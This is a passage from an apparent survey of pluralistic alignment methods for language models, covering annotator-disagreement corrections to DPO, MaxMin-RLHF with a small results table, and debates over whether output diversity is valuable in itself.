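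Information about annotators can help, since several votes from the same person can separate firm disagreement from indifference. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of votes by the same person to estimate how much reward differences vary between users, and then correct DPO's formula for the probability of a vote:

P(y₁ beats y₂) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V,

where m is the average reward difference, V is its variance across users and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. The correction is only approximate. With a vote from every type of user on every pair, a DPO-style method can learn the right policy, but only by discarding all pairs on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent method of this kind can use the discarded pairs. They conclude that using the data efficiently requires separate reward models, which cost more to train and store.

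Halpern and colleagues are more optimistic about collecting better data. They cite results showing that, under certain assumptions about how rewards depend on an answer's features, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of voter in a population. A developer could then optimize measures other than the average. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

### Rewards for separate groups

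Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give up the single average. They maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off:

minimum over groups g of E_q[r_g(y)], minus β × KL(q‖p),

where r_g is a reward model for group g. To find the groups, the method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats. It then trains the policy in rounds, each time improving the reward of the group that is currently lowest.

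The method was tested on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of users. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often the trained policy's answers beat the original model's by each group's standard.

| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
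| One reward, groups 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60% |

With a 10-to-1 imbalance, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin flip would. MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority a much higher win rate and did not appear to make the majority worse off. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The groups were also simulated with clearly different tastes, which makes them easier to separate than real groups.

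The method protects each group's satisfaction, which doesn't always preserve diversity. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, and tea the reverse. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy recommends each drink half the time, however small one group is. If we add cola, worth 0.6 to both groups, the best policy always recommends cola. This removes all variety but raises each group's average utility from 0.5 to 0.6.

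Shirali and colleagues object to the MaxMin objective itself. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change any votes, but it can change which group counts as worst off and therefore which policy is optimal. They prove that, under mild conditions, any rule that combines the groups' rewards for an answer and is unaffected by such shifts must be a weighted average. Measuring each group's gain over the reference policy p would cancel the shift, but p may already serve one group better than another.

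Group-specific rewards can also produce several policies instead of one compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed votes, without first sorting annotators into groups. A developer could show users one answer from each resulting policy, pick a policy at random for each request, or choose the one that best fits the user. Halpern and colleagues add that personalization may reinforce people's existing views and narrow what they read.

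### Is diversity valuable in itself?

If the goal is to maximize average utility, there is a good case for a policy that simply returns the best answer. A policy's average utility is the average of its answers' utilities, weighted by how often it gives each one, so no mixture can beat the best single answer. Suppose 80 percent of users value only coffee and 20 percent value only tea. Always recommending coffee gives an average utility of 0.8. Recommending the drinks in proportion to their support gives 0.68, because tea drinkers usually get coffee and coffee drinkers sometimes get tea. Asking users which they prefer could give 1.

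On this view, anyone who wants diversity should put it in the objective. *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding an entropy term to a utility term based on signals such as upvotes. Both terms are estimated from logged answers using importance weights. These weights differ from those used for ESS here because the method averages log-probabilities over tokens to make answers of different lengths comparable. The entropy term rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more answers, whether or not neglected groups prefer them. The proportional training methods described earlier tie variety more closely to people's votes.

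Sorensen and colleagues argue that diversity matters beyond individual satisfaction, because many societies see accepting competing values as good in itself and because exposure to different ideas improves deliberation. They also cite evidence that outcomes become less fair when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. If a hundred employers screen applicants with the same model, someone it rejects may be turned down by all of them. Halpern and colleagues mention a more practical benefit in creative work, where choosing randomly among several policies keeps a model from recycling the same few high-scoring responses.

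The case for returning the best answer depends on the developer being able to identify it, which pooled votes do not always allow. It also depends on judging each answer separately, but the harm in the hiring example depends on what the model tells everyone else. Even with these problems, random variety is not a good substitute for a better objective.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend treating what people believe and how a system should act on those beliefs as separate questions. A model that estimates public opinion should reproduce the actual distribution of opinions, while a tool for public debate might deliberately give neglected arguments more space. They also note that none of the studies that met their criteria tested whether a model presents the range of views held within a particular country or subgroup.
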